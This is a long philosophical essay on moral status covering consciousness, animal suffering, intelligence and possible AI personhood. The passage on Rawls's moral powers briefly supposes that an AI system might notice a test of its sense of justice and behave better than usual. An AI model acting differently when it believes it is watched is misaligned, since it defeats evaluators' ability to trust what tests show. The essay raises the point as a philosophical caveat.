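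Developers also shape what AI systems seem to value, which might mean that no such system could be autonomous. When Qureshi raises this, Mogensen says he doesn't know. Parents shape their children's values too, and philosophers haven't agreed on what distinguishes manipulation from an upbringing. If earlier causes determine every event, then factors outside our control have shaped all our values, and a strict rule about how an autonomous being must acquire its values might exclude us as well.

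Autonomy is a better test than agency because it excludes thermostats and chess programs. But Mogensen suspects that autonomy may require consciousness. To direct its life rationally, a being needs justified beliefs, and experience may be what justifies ours. A woman is justified in believing that it is raining because she sees the rain. A zombie, which has no experiences, would detect the rain just as reliably, but perhaps nothing would justify its belief. People who think a reliable process is enough to justify a belief would say that the zombie's belief is justified too, and Mogensen isn't sure.

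### Why consciousness may be a poor foundation

These arguments assume that consciousness is the obvious basis for moral status and address whether anything else would be enough. But in 2022 the philosopher François Kammerer argued that consciousness is probably a bad basis. His argument assumes materialism, the view that the mind is entirely physical.

When you burn your hand, the pain seems simple, private and immediately known, and not at all like the activity of nerve cells. Kammerer thinks a materialist can respond either that consciousness, as we ordinarily conceive of it, is an illusion and doesn't exist, or that it exists but is very different from how it seems to us.

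If phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist, moral status can't depend on it. Everyone on both tracks in Chalmers's trolley case would then be a zombie in the strict sense. Since we presumably still matter, something else must explain why.

Kammerer sees two further problems if consciousness is a physical process that we misperceive. One is that there may be no fact about which beings have it. In Mogensen's analogy, a man looks out of his cabin every morning at a blurred shape on a distant mountain and thinks, "It's one of those again." The shapes are deer. One day a robot deer wanders across the mountain. There may be no answer to whether it is "one of those", because the man never decided whether he meant deer or anything that looks like them from that distance.

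We learned to use the word "pain" for a feeling without knowing which process in our brains it referred to. Another species or a machine might share the general pattern of that process but not its biology. There might then be no fact about whether it feels pain, even if we knew everything about how it works. Kammerer thinks moral status can't depend on a question we could settle only by choosing how to use a word.

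The other problem concerns our reasons for thinking that pain is bad. We seem to know this directly from our own experience, so it seems more certain than almost any other moral claim. But if that experience misleads us about what pain is, we have less reason to trust it about how bad pain is. Kammerer concludes that the belief that pain is bad is at best an ordinary moral judgement, which could be wrong like any other.

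He prefers to base ethics on desires, which scientists can study from the outside. On this view, a broken wing is bad for a sparrow because the sparrow wants the pain to stop, not because of how the pain feels. He thinks desires range from very simple forms of valuing, perhaps even in bacteria, to a person's deepest commitments, and that these differences matter morally.

The concept of desire is vague too, so it may be no improvement on consciousness. Kammerer can answer that desire comes in degrees, just as lukewarm water has a definite temperature even if there is no fact about whether it is hot. But desires differ in several ways, such as strength, duration and how much thought goes into them. No single scale combines these, and choosing a scale may be as arbitrary as deciding whether the robot counts as a deer.

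His point about justification is harder to answer, but it does little to show that zombies matter morally. We learn that thwarting desires is bad mostly from cases where it hurts. If we can no longer trust our sense that the hurt is bad, that gives us no reason to think that thwarting desires is bad when it doesn't hurt. And people who reject materialism, as Chalmers does, can reject the argument from the start.

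### Intelligent machines and Rawls's two powers

Philosophical zombies are hypothetical, but some existing machines are plainly intelligent and may well feel nothing. In *Artificial Persons*, Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar give the example of Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic. It found serious security flaws in all the major operating systems and web browsers, almost always without human guidance after an initial prompt.

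Researchers disagree about whether such systems could be conscious. Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness depends on biological mechanisms, which computers lack. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argued the same year that we should give moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious. Eric Schwitzgebel wrote in 2026 that no one, including the experts, knows whether such systems could be conscious.

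Howells-Whitaker and Lazar avoid this dispute by supposing that an AI system has no experiences and asking whether it could still be a person. They take their test from Rawls's later work, which starts from the fact that people in a free society will always disagree about religion, the mind and the good life. Such a society can't fairly base citizenship on one side's answers, so Rawls based it on two abilities he called the moral powers.

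One is the capacity for a sense of justice, the ability to understand, apply and act from fair terms of cooperation. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes one's own life worthwhile. Anyone who has both to the required minimum is a full and equal member of society.

An unconscious system could presumably learn principles of justice and apply them to cases, but whether it could act from them is less clear. If a shopkeeper gives the right change only when customers count it, he conforms to honesty but doesn't act from it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think the important difference between him and an honest shopkeeper is reliability, because the honest one gives the right change even when he could get away with cheating. Engineers could build a reliable machine and test it, for instance by putting it in the majority in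 one simulated vote and in the minority in another. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a clever system might notice the test and behave better than usual.

Rawls's sense of justice requires more than reliably following rules. A chess program never makes an illegal move, even when one would win the game, but it lacks a sense of justice because it doesn't understand the rules as fair to its opponent.

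Another objection concerns the capacity for a conception of the good. It isn't good for a spreadsheet to show a profit or bad for it to show a loss, so why should anything be good for an unconscious AI system? Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that this assumes welfare depends on feeling, which many people deny. An artist who cares about her work and not at all about her own happiness still has a conception of the good.

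More importantly, they argue that in Rawls's theory, citizens' claims don't depend on their welfare. Rawls thought society owes people a fair share of things that help with almost any plan, such as liberty and income, however strongly they feel about their plans. Such a share could help an AI system devoted to science, which could spend its income on computing time, but not a spreadsheet, which has no plans to pursue or reconsider.

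Someone might still object that only a conscious being can really understand justice. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar compare this to insisting on champagne when another sparkling wine would do just as well, and ask what real understanding would add to fair cooperation. Machines might work beside us for years, keep to the rules, help produce our wealth, and then ask for a share. If we refused them any share because they have no feelings, no argument they offered would make a difference, even though they could do everything fair cooperation required of them.

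Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also argue that whatever gives a being a certain status should be important enough to justify that status. Suppose a machine has both moral powers but feels nothing, and an upgrade gives it as much feeling as a shrimp. If persons must be able to feel, this tiny change turns something with the status of a chair into a full citizen. Requiring more feeling than that might exclude a human whose pleasures and pains were unusually faint, an outcome they find ghastly.

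They don't think any present AI system is a person. Language models can reason well about moral theories, but their conduct is too inconsistent for a sense of justice. They call it "presently fanciful" that today's systems could pursue a conception of the good over a lifetime, as a human does. They doubt that a language model alone could ever have the two powers, and they don't expect the powers to emerge spontaneously in future systems. Developers would probably have to design for them by giving a system lasting memory and stable commitments. They think developers will probably do this eventually, so they want researchers to measure progress towards the two powers as well as look for signs of feeling.

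If artificial persons existed, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar wouldn't simply give them the same rights as humans. A system that could copy itself a thousand times before an election would make "one person, one vote" unworkable. They tentatively conclude that we would have to work out new principles for a society with such different members.

### The sentientist's reply

Sentientists, who think that only beings with feelings have moral status, can accept much of this and still deny that the machines matter for their own sake. They can reply that Rawls's account of citizenship didn't need to mention feeling because all the citizens he had in mind could feel. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar anticipate this reply. They say that even if Rawls took feeling for granted, we should add it as a requirement only if it contributes to the role that citizens play.

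A sentientist can answer that only beings that feel can benefit from cooperation. Machines without feeling might cooperate well, but we have fair terms of cooperation for the sake of those who live under them. If the machines get no share of the wealth they helped to produce, that isn't bad for them, because they have no point of view. The artist who doesn't care about happiness is no counterexample, since she is conscious and her work means something to her.

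Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would reply that the machine is worse off because it has fewer means to pursue its ends. They also think it would be paternalistic to tell a machine that what it calls its own good isn't really good for it. But paternalism is a wrong done to someone whose judgement deserves respect, and the dispute is partly about whether the machine is such a being. As with the chess program, though the agent is now far more sophisticated, the question is whether setting and revising its own ends is enough to make failing to achieve them bad for a being.

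The shrimp argument is weaker than it looks, because a small change can make a large difference when everything else is already in place. Switching on a projector's lamp turns a blank screen into a film, even though the lamp isn't what makes the film worth watching. Consciousness may work like this if Chalmers is right that it allows other things to be good for a being. A sentientist can add that not just any feeling would make this difference. If the upgraded machine felt only an occasional faint warmth unrelated to its plans, its plans would matter to it no more than before.

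Companies are another problem for the view that cooperation is enough. A company can keep agreements, revise its goals and argue for its share in court, and the law treats it as a person for some purposes. Yet few people think closing a company wrongs the company itself, as opposed to its workers or owners. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could say that a company's goals come from the people who run it, while an artificial person would have goals of its own. The difference is real, but a sentientist will still ask why unfelt goals matter more in a single machine than in a group.

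This dispute doesn't make the sparrow's pain unimportant. Rawls left animals such as the sparrow outside the scope of justice because they lack both moral powers, but he thought we owe them compassion. Someone could accept artificial persons and still think it wrong to hurt a sparrow, for reasons unrelated to citizenship.

Accepting them also wouldn't show that greater intelligence matters. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar require only abilities roughly like those of an ordinary human. An unconscious machine that could prove theorems beyond any mathematician, but couldn't reconsider its aims or recognise anyone else's claims, would fail their test just as the chess program does.

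## Whether the same harm counts for more in a more intelligent victim

A machine without feelings has no pain to compare with a sparrow's. But a far more intelligent being that can feel might burn itself on the same hot wire as a sparrow and be in equal pain for the same length of time, with no after-effects. If its pain still matters more because it is more intelligent, then intelligence adds moral weight to a harm without making the harm larger.

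The rules on laboratory animals suggested that people are more confident that lower moral status weakens the case against killing than that it weakens the case against causing pain. McMahan sees the same pattern elsewhere. Defenders of abortion often argue that killing a foetus needs less justification than killing an adult because a foetus has a lower moral status, yet they accept that an abortion must not cause it unnecessary pain. Similarly, more and more people who eat meat want it to come from animals that didn't suffer on factory farms.

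### A creature with no past or future

McMahan's test case is the creature without memory or desire that he uses to separate moral standing from moral status. He calls it an "unconnected individual" because nothing in its mind links it to its own past or future. Some very simple animals may be like this, but his argument requires only that one could exist.

McMahan thinks the unconnected individual's pain is bad and that we have a reason to stop it, even though the creature is hardly more than the place where the pain happens, whereas a person has a character, memories and plans that hold together over many years. He rejects some philosophers' view that a being's welfare can matter only if the being itself matters, because it implies that it makes no difference whether the unconnected individual is in agony or enjoying itself.

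So McMahan distinguishes two reasons not to hurt someone, that the pain is bad and that the victim matters. Only the first applies to the unconnected individual. He finds it hard to believe that our reason to spare this individual pain is as strong as our reason to spare a person an equal pain.

But it isn't clear that the two pains could be equal. McMahan says the creature finds its pain unpleasant, but a creature without desires can't want the pain to stop. Anyone who thinks pain is bad partly because the sufferer wants it to stop will conclude that this creature's pain is less bad than a person's, so the example doesn't compare equal harms. Even if McMahan is right about the example, we can learn little from it about intelligence, because a dog also has memories and desires, and a sparrow probably has some. The example may show only that it matters whether there is someone who suffers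 the pain.

### Adding and multiplying

If the victim's status does strengthen the reason to prevent pain, we need to know how status and the badness of the pain combine. McMahan imagines that we can prevent either suffering of -100 in an unconnected individual or suffering of -90 in a person. We could add a fixed amount for the person's status, or we could multiply the badness of her suffering by a number such as 2. The table shows how strong the reason to help is in each case, with a pinprick added for comparison.

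| How status counts | Creature's suffering of 100 | Person's suffering of 90 | Person's pinprick of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100 | 90 | 1 |
| Adds a fixed 20 | 100 | 110 | 21 |
| Doubles the badness | 100 | 180 | 2 |

McMahan doubts that a person's higher status adds a fixed amount to our reason to spare them suffering. If it always added 20, we should spare a person a pinprick rather than spare a creature of lower status a pain 20 times as bad. So he thinks the reason based on status must at least get stronger as the suffering gets worse.

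If the reason that status adds grows with the pain, adding and multiplying can give the same total. Suppose status adds a reason exactly as strong as the badness of the pain. The person's suffering then counts for 90 + 90 = 180, the same as if we had doubled it. In general, if the badness is *b* and status adds *k* times as much, the total is *b* + *kb* = (1 + *k*)*b*. The models differ only if the reason from status grows faster or more slowly than the pain does. McMahan suspects that adding is the better way to think of it.

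Kagan multiplies too, but he sets the figure for persons at 1 and gives animals fractions. If an animal has half a person's status, suffering of -10 makes the world worse by 10 when a person undergoes it and by only 5 when the animal does. Sebo (2019), in a review of Kagan's book *How to Count Animals*, explains that status on this view depends mainly on a being's capacity for welfare and how developed its agency is. Intelligence contributes to both but is not the same as either. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan sketches possible levels, putting parrots with dogs and pigs, and most other birds lower down with fish and reptiles. He doesn't say what number a sparrow would get.

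McMahan objects to the fractions because they imply that our reason to prevent an animal's pain is weaker than the badness of the pain warrants. He would rather begin with the full badness of the pain and let status add to it. But he sees an easy repair. Kagan says it is arbitrary to set persons at 1, so Kagan could give 1 to the unconnected individual, 2 to persons and something in between to most animals. With no figure below 1, an animal's pain would count for at least half as much as an equal human pain. For the sparrow's burn to count for only a fifth as much as the intelligent being's, the intelligent being's figure would have to be at least 5.

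Multiplying works much less well for killing. On the earlier made-up figures, to make the intelligent being's death worse than the sparrow's, we would have to multiply its interest by more than 22 if it had one day left, and by more than 31,000 if it had one minute left. The less time it had, the more we would have to multiply. McMahan's case of a woman who wants to live, but whose future will be bad on balance, shows the problem even more clearly. Suppose a painless death would benefit her by 20. If we double that because she is a person, her high status gives us a stronger reason to kill her. So whatever makes it wrong to kill her can't be a multiple of the harm.

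Multiplying can also count the same advantage twice. With 50 years left, the intelligent being lost about 83 times as much welfare as the sparrow. If we give the sparrow a status of 0.2, the ratio grows to about 417. But on Kagan's view, the sparrow's status is low partly because it is capable of less welfare, and its smaller loss already reflected that.

### "Pain is pain"

Singer answers that "pain is pain". Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, quote his longer version, on which a pain's badness depends on its intensity and duration, whether a human or an animal feels it. DeGrazia asks how someone's intelligence could be relevant to how much a given amount of pain matters. If we know how much a burn hurts and for how long, the victim's intelligence does seem irrelevant.

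Their claim is narrow enough to allow that intelligence can make a pain worse or milder, or make it interfere with more of the victim's life. It also allows other reasons to favour one victim, such as that she is worse off or that the other deserves to suffer. Kagan calls the view unitarianism because it recognises only one moral status, which people and animals share.

To test the view, Kagan imagines a human and a mouse with equally painful toothaches, and thinks it more important to treat the human. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, agrees, but thinks the reason is that people with toothache can't study or enjoy their friends' company properly. His own example removes these side effects. A human who is walking along doing nothing in particular stubs a toe, and so does a dog. Both feel the same unexpected pain, which soon fades and is forgotten at once. Lloyd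 thinks the two pains matter equally, and he would prevent the dog's if it were slightly worse. He suspects that people who disagree simply find it harder to imagine being a dog.

Lloyd accepts that status might still matter when the harm is severe. Suppose a pain of size *h* counts for *h* in a dog and for *h* + *h*²/100 in a human. A stubbed toe with a pain of size 1 counts for 1 in the dog and 1.01 in the human, but an agony of size 100 counts for 100 in the dog and 200 in the human. This formula fits Lloyd's judgement about the toes, but it makes intelligence matter most when the pain is so bad that the victim can hardly think.

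Kagan's main argument against unitarianism concerns fairness. Suppose that a mouse and a person have equally bad headaches, and that we should give priority to whoever has the worse life overall. Since mice generally have much less welfare than people, a unitarian who accepts this priority should treat the mouse first, and should almost always put mice before people. Kagan finds this unacceptable and avoids it by giving animals weaker claims. But a unitarian could instead reject priority for the worse off, as many utilitarians do. Dustin Crummett argues that Kagan's own view faces a similar problem, and that any reply open to Kagan is open to unitarians too.

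Sebo also distrusts the judgements behind Kagan's examples. We underestimate what animals can feel and do, and we would have to change much of how we live if they mattered as much as we do. We have relationships with other humans and know better how to help them, which can give us stronger duties to them even if they don't have a higher status. Kagan could tell us to adjust our judgements in the animals' favour, but Sebo replies that our sense of how much to adjust would be biased in the same way.

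### The kidney stones and the coin

McMahan tests Singer's view on his own worst physical pain, which came from kidney stones. Much of the time it filled his whole mind and left no room for thought. He thinks a dog or a chimpanzee could have almost exactly the same experience. Suppose a stranger finds McMahan and an animal both in this state and can help only one. McMahan thinks the stranger should help him. But suppose the stranger tosses a coin instead, and the animal wins.

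The stranger saw two victims in equal agony and gave them an equal chance. McMahan thinks he could complain that people owe each other some loyalty, or that he was missing more because of the pain than the animal was. He doubts that he could honestly complain that the stranger had ignored his higher status.

This inclines McMahan to agree with Singer about pain while holding that status affects how wrong it is to kill. But he thinks the two views are hard to defend together. Pain is bad in itself, whereas death is bad mainly because it prevents good things. It would be strange if a person's status gave us an extra reason not to take away her future pleasures but no extra reason not to torture her. If anything, we would expect the opposite, since most people think it worse to make someone suffer than to deprive her of an equal amount of happiness.

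Someone might answer that killing is special because it destroys the being that has the status. McMahan replies that destroying a person is not always an offence against her status. Death may be good for her if her only alternative is a life of suffering and she doesn't object. So he concludes, with some discomfort, that an animal's pain probably matters less than an equal human pain, but he can hardly believe it matters much less.

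His argument may overlook the difference between choosing whom to help and hurting someone. The stranger with the coin only chooses whom to help. Suppose instead that he could cure a third patient only by inflicting an hour of agony on either McMahan or the dog, and McMahan refused. If the stranger chose him anyway, McMahan would have a complaint that he didn't have about the coin, because the stranger would be using him against his will. So a person's status might restrict what others may do to her without making her pain any worse than a dog's.

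### Caplan, Huemer and the price of a cow

McMahan thinks an animal's pain matters at most a little less than ours. Caplan thinks it matters almost infinitely less. He and Huemer argued about this in a series of blog posts in 2016.

Caplan observed that even the people who care most about animals kill huge numbers of bugs by driving cars and living in houses, and that they hardly try to find out whether bugs suffer. He concluded that they must really find it obvious that a very stupid creature's pain hardly matters. In his view, how bad a pain is depends on how intelligent the sufferer is and how intelligent it will normally become. He added the second part to protect babies. If a creature looked human but had the mind of a bug and always would, he thought we could treat it as a bug.

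People's behaviour is weak evidence here, since many also give less to charity than they believe they should. They may also doubt that insects feel anything. Huemer (2016) added that we would have to give up civilisation to stop killing bugs, which is a much better excuse than liking the taste of meat. Caplan replied that we could kill far fewer bugs by driving 10 per cent less, and that he would find this easier than giving up animal products. In *Bryan Caplan Replied To Me On Bugs*, Adelstein says Caplan's main objection is that there are so many insects that, if they mattered, nearly everything that matters morally would concern them.

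Huemer compares two people, Jeb, who has normal intelligence, and Don, who has a severe intellectual disability. Someone is considering torturing one of them for fun, with no further consequences. Huemer doesn't find it obvious that torturing Jeb would be worse at all, and he thinks calling it ten times worse would be a stretch. He then asks what follows if we discount animals' suffering anyway. He assumes that farms slaughter 50 billion land animals a year and that nearly all of them have lived in conditions we would call torture if a person were kept in them.

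| How much an animal's suffering counts beside a human's | Number of tortured people that would be as bad |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 5 billion |
| One hundredth | 500 million |
| One thousandth | 50 million |
| One millionth | 50,000 |

The first three rows are Huemer's. The last comes from Caplan, who thought that even a thousandth was too much and said he would sacrifice a million cows to save one creature of normal human intelligence, if cows gave people no enjoyment. He was talking about lives, but if we apply the same rate to suffering, farming is as bad as torturing 50,000 people. That would still be an appalling amount of harm to inflict for better dinners. Caplan later said on Econlib that an enormous amount of something only slightly bad would still not be enormously bad. To defend that, he has to deny that the animals' pains simply add up, just as someone who prefers Haydn's life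 to the oyster's has to deny that the oyster's years simply add up.

In *Yet Another Reply to Huemer on the Ethical Treatment of Animals*, Caplan accepted that his view matched Huemer's curve, which is flat, then very steep, then flat again as intelligence rises. Huemer had objected that only our own convenience explains this shape. The curve, he said, rises sharply just above the animals we like to eat and levels off before anyone more intelligent than us could use it to justify mistreating us. He compared it to a slave-owner's theory that people's welfare suddenly matters much less if their skin is any darker than a suntanned European's. He thought a straight line or a simple curve would be more natural.

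Caplan replied that a straight line might be enough, because cows can't follow even a simple argument and may be vastly less intelligent than we are. He also rejected the comparison with skin colour, since he finds it obvious that mental traits, unlike physical ones, affect how much a being matters. But this doesn't show that every mental trait affects how much pain matters. Memory is a mental trait, and few people would think a burn mattered less because the victim was forgetful.

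The argument about the curve's shape matters less than it seems. David Friedman commented under Huemer's post that it makes sense to call a human more intelligent than an ant, but not a million times as intelligent. Without a proper unit of intelligence, we can turn any rising curve into a straight line by stretching the scale wherever the curve is steep. Huemer therefore can't refute Caplan by pointing to a bend, nor can Caplan make his view more natural by straightening it. They still have to settle whether a cow's agony matters a million times less than the same agony in a human.

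Caplan finds it self-evident that creatures of human intelligence matter vastly more, but his examples mostly concern whose life to save. A person may lose much more than a cow by dying, so these examples don't hold the harm fixed. If a cow had kidney stones like McMahan's, and the same pain filled its whole mind, it would be much harder to believe that its pain was a millionth as bad as his.

Caplan also saw no reason to believe Huemer's suggestion that less intelligent creatures are less conscious of their pains. If anything, he thought, a simple creature would concentrate on its own survival, while more intelligent creatures' minds often wander to impractical subjects. Huemer himself thought it implausible that the difference in consciousness could be large enough to make human pain a million times worse. Caplan ended by saying he feared they had reached an impasse.

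### Utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick discussed a view that gives intelligence a role without making anyone's pain count for more. He called it "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". As Neon Vagabond's *Robert Nozick* quotes it, the view is that we should maximise the total happiness of all living beings and put strict limits, which Nozick called side constraints, on what anyone may do to human beings. If there is a side constraint against killing you, I may not kill you even to save five other people.

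According to Essential Scholars (2022), a guide to Nozick's work, the constraints protect our capacity to plan our lives and act on those plans, which is how Nozick thought people give their lives meaning. So although his slogan mentions people, his reason for protecting them would apply equally to a far more intelligent being that planned its life.

This view can explain most of McMahan's judgements without multipliers. The stranger who tosses a coin over the kidney stones does nothing wrong, because equal pains count equally and he uses nobody. The surgeons may take the pig's organ but not the dying man's, because the constraint protects only the man. The woman whose future is bad may refuse to die, because the constraint doesn't depend on how much she would lose.

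On this view, a being's capacity for thought determines what we may do to it, while its capacity for feeling determines how much its pleasures and pains count. Thought therefore also affects when we may cause pain, since the constraints forbid hurting people as well as killing them. I may not torture one man to spare five others the same torture, but I may hurt one sparrow to spare five sparrows the same pain.

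For that reason the view gives a surprising answer when we are saving lives. Suppose a fire threatens both the sparrow, with three years left, and the intelligent being, with one day left, and we can rescue only one. We wouldn't be using either of them, so the constraint doesn't apply. The sparrow would lose more welfare by dying, so the view implies that we should save it. McMahan would disagree, because he thinks a higher status can also give a being a stronger claim to our help.

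The view's claim about animals is also hard to accept. If only total happiness matters, it is permissible to torture a dog whenever enough spectators each enjoy it a little. Nozick himself doubted that utilitarianism was a complete account of morality even for animals.

Kagan objects to drawing a sharp line between people and animals. Sebo reports him as arguing that the abilities that plausibly give people rights, such as agency and autonomy, come in degrees, and that many animals have them to some extent. Kagan doubts that anyone will find a suitable ability that all people have and all animals lack. In *La ley Conan*, Tavera Villegas uses Nozick's own remarks on animals to argue that animals can have meaningful lives, and so can have rights.

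Kagan would therefore give animals weaker rights instead of none. Lloyd describes one way to do this, on which we may inflict a harm of size *h* only if it does at least *m* times as much good, where *m* rises with the victim's status. If *m* is 1, we simply add up harms and benefits. Most people probably think it would be wrong to take one healthy human's organs without permission to save five others, but acceptable to do the same to a rabbit to save five other rabbits. If all the lives in each case are equally good and equally long, then on this view *m* is more than 5 for the human and no more than 5 for the rabbit.

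Lloyd rejects the idea that animals have a lower status, but he finds it more plausible as a claim about rights than about pain. Being able to plan a career doesn't seem to make a burn any worse, but someone who plans her own life might have a special claim that others not take it over. A sparrow that remembers where it found food and goes back there may have the beginnings of such a claim. If its *m* were 2, we could kill it to save two other sparrows with as much to lose, but not to save one.

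## Whether moral status rises with intelligence or stops at a threshold

If a sparrow has a weaker claim to its life because it plans less well than we do, then a person who plans badly should have a weaker claim than one who plans well, which hardly anyone believes. Most people also think that a human who can't plan at all matters more than an animal that can't. These judgments are the strongest reason to doubt that intelligence makes a being matter more.

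### The argument from species overlap

Porphyry compared humans with animals this way in the third century, when he argued against eating meat, and Bentham did so when he compared a grown horse with a month-old infant. Philosophers now call this the argument from species overlap, because its older name, the argument from marginal cases, implies that some people are marginal. Defenders of animals mostly use it to argue that animals deserve a higher status, but it can also be used as an objection to giving intelligence moral weight.

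1. If intelligence is what gives a being higher moral status, then more intelligent beings have higher status than less intelligent ones, and equally intelligent beings have equal status, whatever their species.
2. Some humans are more intelligent than others.
3. Some humans are no more intelligent than some animals, and never will be.
4. So if intelligence is what gives a being higher status, some humans have higher status than others, and some have no higher status than some animals.
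5. But all humans have equal status, and it is higher than any animal's.
6. So intelligence is not what gives a being higher status.

Nobody denies premise 2. Premise 3 is about people with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* calls "radical cognitive disabilities", which prevent someone from ever becoming self-conscious or reasoning about how to act. The entry defines this group without claiming that any particular person belongs to it, because someone who seems not to understand may just be unable to show it. The premise isn't about infants, who normally grow up to be far more intelligent than any animal. Few philosophers doubt that people with mild or moderate cognitive disabilities have full moral status.

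Premise 5 describes how we already behave. Scientists use primates in painful and often lethal research, but they may not put a person who can't consent into a dangerous study that won't benefit her, even if she understands it no better than a primate would.

One could deny premise 1 by saying that moral status rises with intelligence only up to a threshold. Suppose we could score mental capacity, with an ordinary adult at 100.

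| Being | Score | Status if it keeps rising | Status if it stops rising at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 5 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Dog | 20 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary adult | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Exceptionally clever adult | 150 | 1.5 | 1 |

The threshold makes the two adults equal. But a human who scored 20 would still have only the dog's status, and lowering the threshold to 20 would include both her and the dog. So a threshold answers at most half of the objection.

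In *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, Arneson (1999) calls this difficulty the "Singer Problem", after Peter Singer, who pressed it. The problem is to find a principle that gives humans a higher moral status than animals because of their minds, but gives all humans the same status even though their minds differ.

### Kant and the capacity to set ends

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant distinguishes price from dignity. If a thing has a price, something else of equal worth can replace it. Rational nature has a dignity beyond any price, so nothing can replace a person in this way.

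In a passage that Arneson quotes, Kant recalls despising ignorant people until reading Rousseau taught him to honour everyone. In his mature view, people have dignity because they can choose their own ends and regulate their choices by what morality requires, so learning doesn't matter. A woman who decides to grow vegetables sets herself an end just as fully as one who decides to cure malaria.

Arneson replies by imagining a creature that sets itself an end three times in its life, about once a decade, and the end is always to have lunch now. It can set ends, but few people would think it has the dignity of a person. Persons impress us because they can choose sensible ends at a reasonable pace and weigh complicated reasons for and against them, and some people have much more of this ability than others.

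A Kantian could say that what matters is the will to do what one thinks is right, which a simple person may have as fully as a philosopher. Arneson doubts that everyone has this will equally, since genes and upbringing make it easier for some people to follow their consciences. He also doubts that it is always good, because if someone is always wrong about what morality requires, everyone may be better off if that person is too weak-willed to act on those conclusions.

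Kant can easily explain why destroying the more intelligent being is worse. If it can set ends and act morally, it has a dignity that the sparrow lacks, even in its last minute of life. But Kant rejects step 1 of the sparrow argument, because he thinks we owe the sparrow nothing. He would accept step 4 only if "intelligence" meant practical reason, and even then a far more intelligent being would have no more dignity than an ordinary human. His view also seems to deny dignity to humans who can't set ends.

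### Rawls's circle and Arneson's question

Rawls called the basis of equality a range property, and his example is being inside a circle. A point near the edge is inside the circle just as much as the point at the centre. Similarly, anyone who has the two moral powers (a sense of justice and a conception of the good) to the required minimum degree is a moral person just as much as anyone else.

Arneson agrees that these powers matter, but he asks why having more of them shouldn't matter more. He raises the same worry about the Kantian view, which he compares to a theory that height gives people moral status and that everyone over six feet is a first-class citizen. If height is so important, why doesn't someone seven feet tall rank above someone barely over six? The idea of a range property is coherent, but that doesn't give us a reason to ignore differences within the range.

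It is also unclear where to put the threshold, and Rawls doesn't say. Arneson allows that it could be a wide band, with beings inside the band having no definite status, so that a tiny difference in ability never separates a person from a non-person. But the band doesn't settle whether differences above it matter. Someone could claim that the gap between the most perceptive saints and the most unreflective villains matters just as much as the gap between beings just above the band and beings inside it. Arneson doesn't believe this claim, but he can't find the mistake in it.

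Sometimes the purpose of a threshold explains why differences above it don't count. A driving test checks whether people can drive safely, so a racing driver has no more right to use the road than anyone else who has passed. Rawls can explain his threshold in a similar way. He wanted to know who should be an equal member of a society based on fair cooperation. Anyone who can understand fair terms and keep to them qualifies, so a brilliant judge has no claim to more votes than a bus driver.

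This is a good answer about citizenship, but the wrongness of killing may not depend on it. Killing a castaway who would never have met anyone again is still wrong, and it is hard to believe that this is because the castaway would have been good at cooperating.

A better explanation might be that a person who can understand and decide what happens to her has authority over her own life. Children gain this authority gradually, as they become able to use it. But once a patient is able to refuse an operation, a cleverer patient's refusal doesn't count for more than hers. A cleverer person may give her better advice but still can't overrule her. Arneson could ask why authority stops growing at that point. The natural answer is that she already has full authority over her own life. This explains why killing two people of different intelligence against their will can be equally wrong, but not why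 we should give them equal shares of medicine when neither has refused anything.

Philosophers are still working on the problem. Floris (2023) calls it the variations objection in *Contingency, arbitrariness, and the basis of moral equality*. The paper describes the range property as an influential reply that does not explain exactly why variations above the threshold are irrelevant.

Arneson also considers dropping equal status as a basic principle. We are bad at measuring one another's rationality, and prejudice makes us worse at it, so perhaps we should treat people as equals because any attempt to rank them would go wrong. He doubts that this captures what people believe. He thinks his right to live as he chooses counts for as much as anyone else's, even when the other person is undisputedly more intelligent.

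Rawls can accept step 1 of the sparrow argument, since he thought we owe animals compassion. He would reject step 4 if it means that intelligence as such explains the gap, because he would not count a superb calculator without a sense of justice among the beings owed justice. His theory can explain why we owe the more intelligent being justice as well as compassion, but he never meant it to measure how much worse one killing is than another.

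### Singer and McMahan accept much of the conclusion

Singer rejects premise 5. He thinks we should give equal weight to equal interests, not to humans as such, so a human's mental capacities matter only through the interests they make possible. On his view, step 4 of the sparrow argument fails because the more intelligent being has more preferences about its future, which death would thwart.

Arneson points out that inequality can return through differences in people's interests. If more complex minds have richer interests, a genius has richer interests than an ordinary person, just as an ordinary person has richer interests than a baboon. Whether the genius should then get more depends on what makes a life good. If only pleasure does, people who can feel equal pleasure have equally weighty interests. If great intellectual achievements are far better than anything else, the interests of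 people incapable of them will count for very little in comparison.

So the objection also applies to people who say only that thinking makes a life better. They don't have to say that anyone has a higher status, but if they could save only one of two drowning people, a mathematician and a bus driver, they would have a reason to save the mathematician. They could reply that the bus driver's friendships and jokes may be as good for him as proofs are for the mathematician, and that nobody can reliably compare the two. But then they would have to be just as cautious about ranking a sparrow's life below that of a more intelligent being.

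McMahan keeps the idea of higher status and accepts much of what follows from it. In *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, he describes asking his students why killing one of them would be worse than killing a squirrel outside the window. They mention self-consciousness, planning, language, rationality, free will and knowing right from wrong. He can't recall anyone answering that humans have souls or belong to the human species. He thinks the students are right, and that our higher status comes from our higher psychological capacities.

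He accepts that humans without those capacities can't have the same status for the same reason. In a passage of *The Ethics of Killing* that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he concludes that we should revise our beliefs about such humans somewhat and our beliefs about animals much more. He doesn't think we can close the gap just by treating animals better. Some infants are born without most of the brain and can never be conscious. If killing such an infant is as wrong as people traditionally think, then killing an animal that could never be conscious must be equally wrong, which he finds unacceptable.

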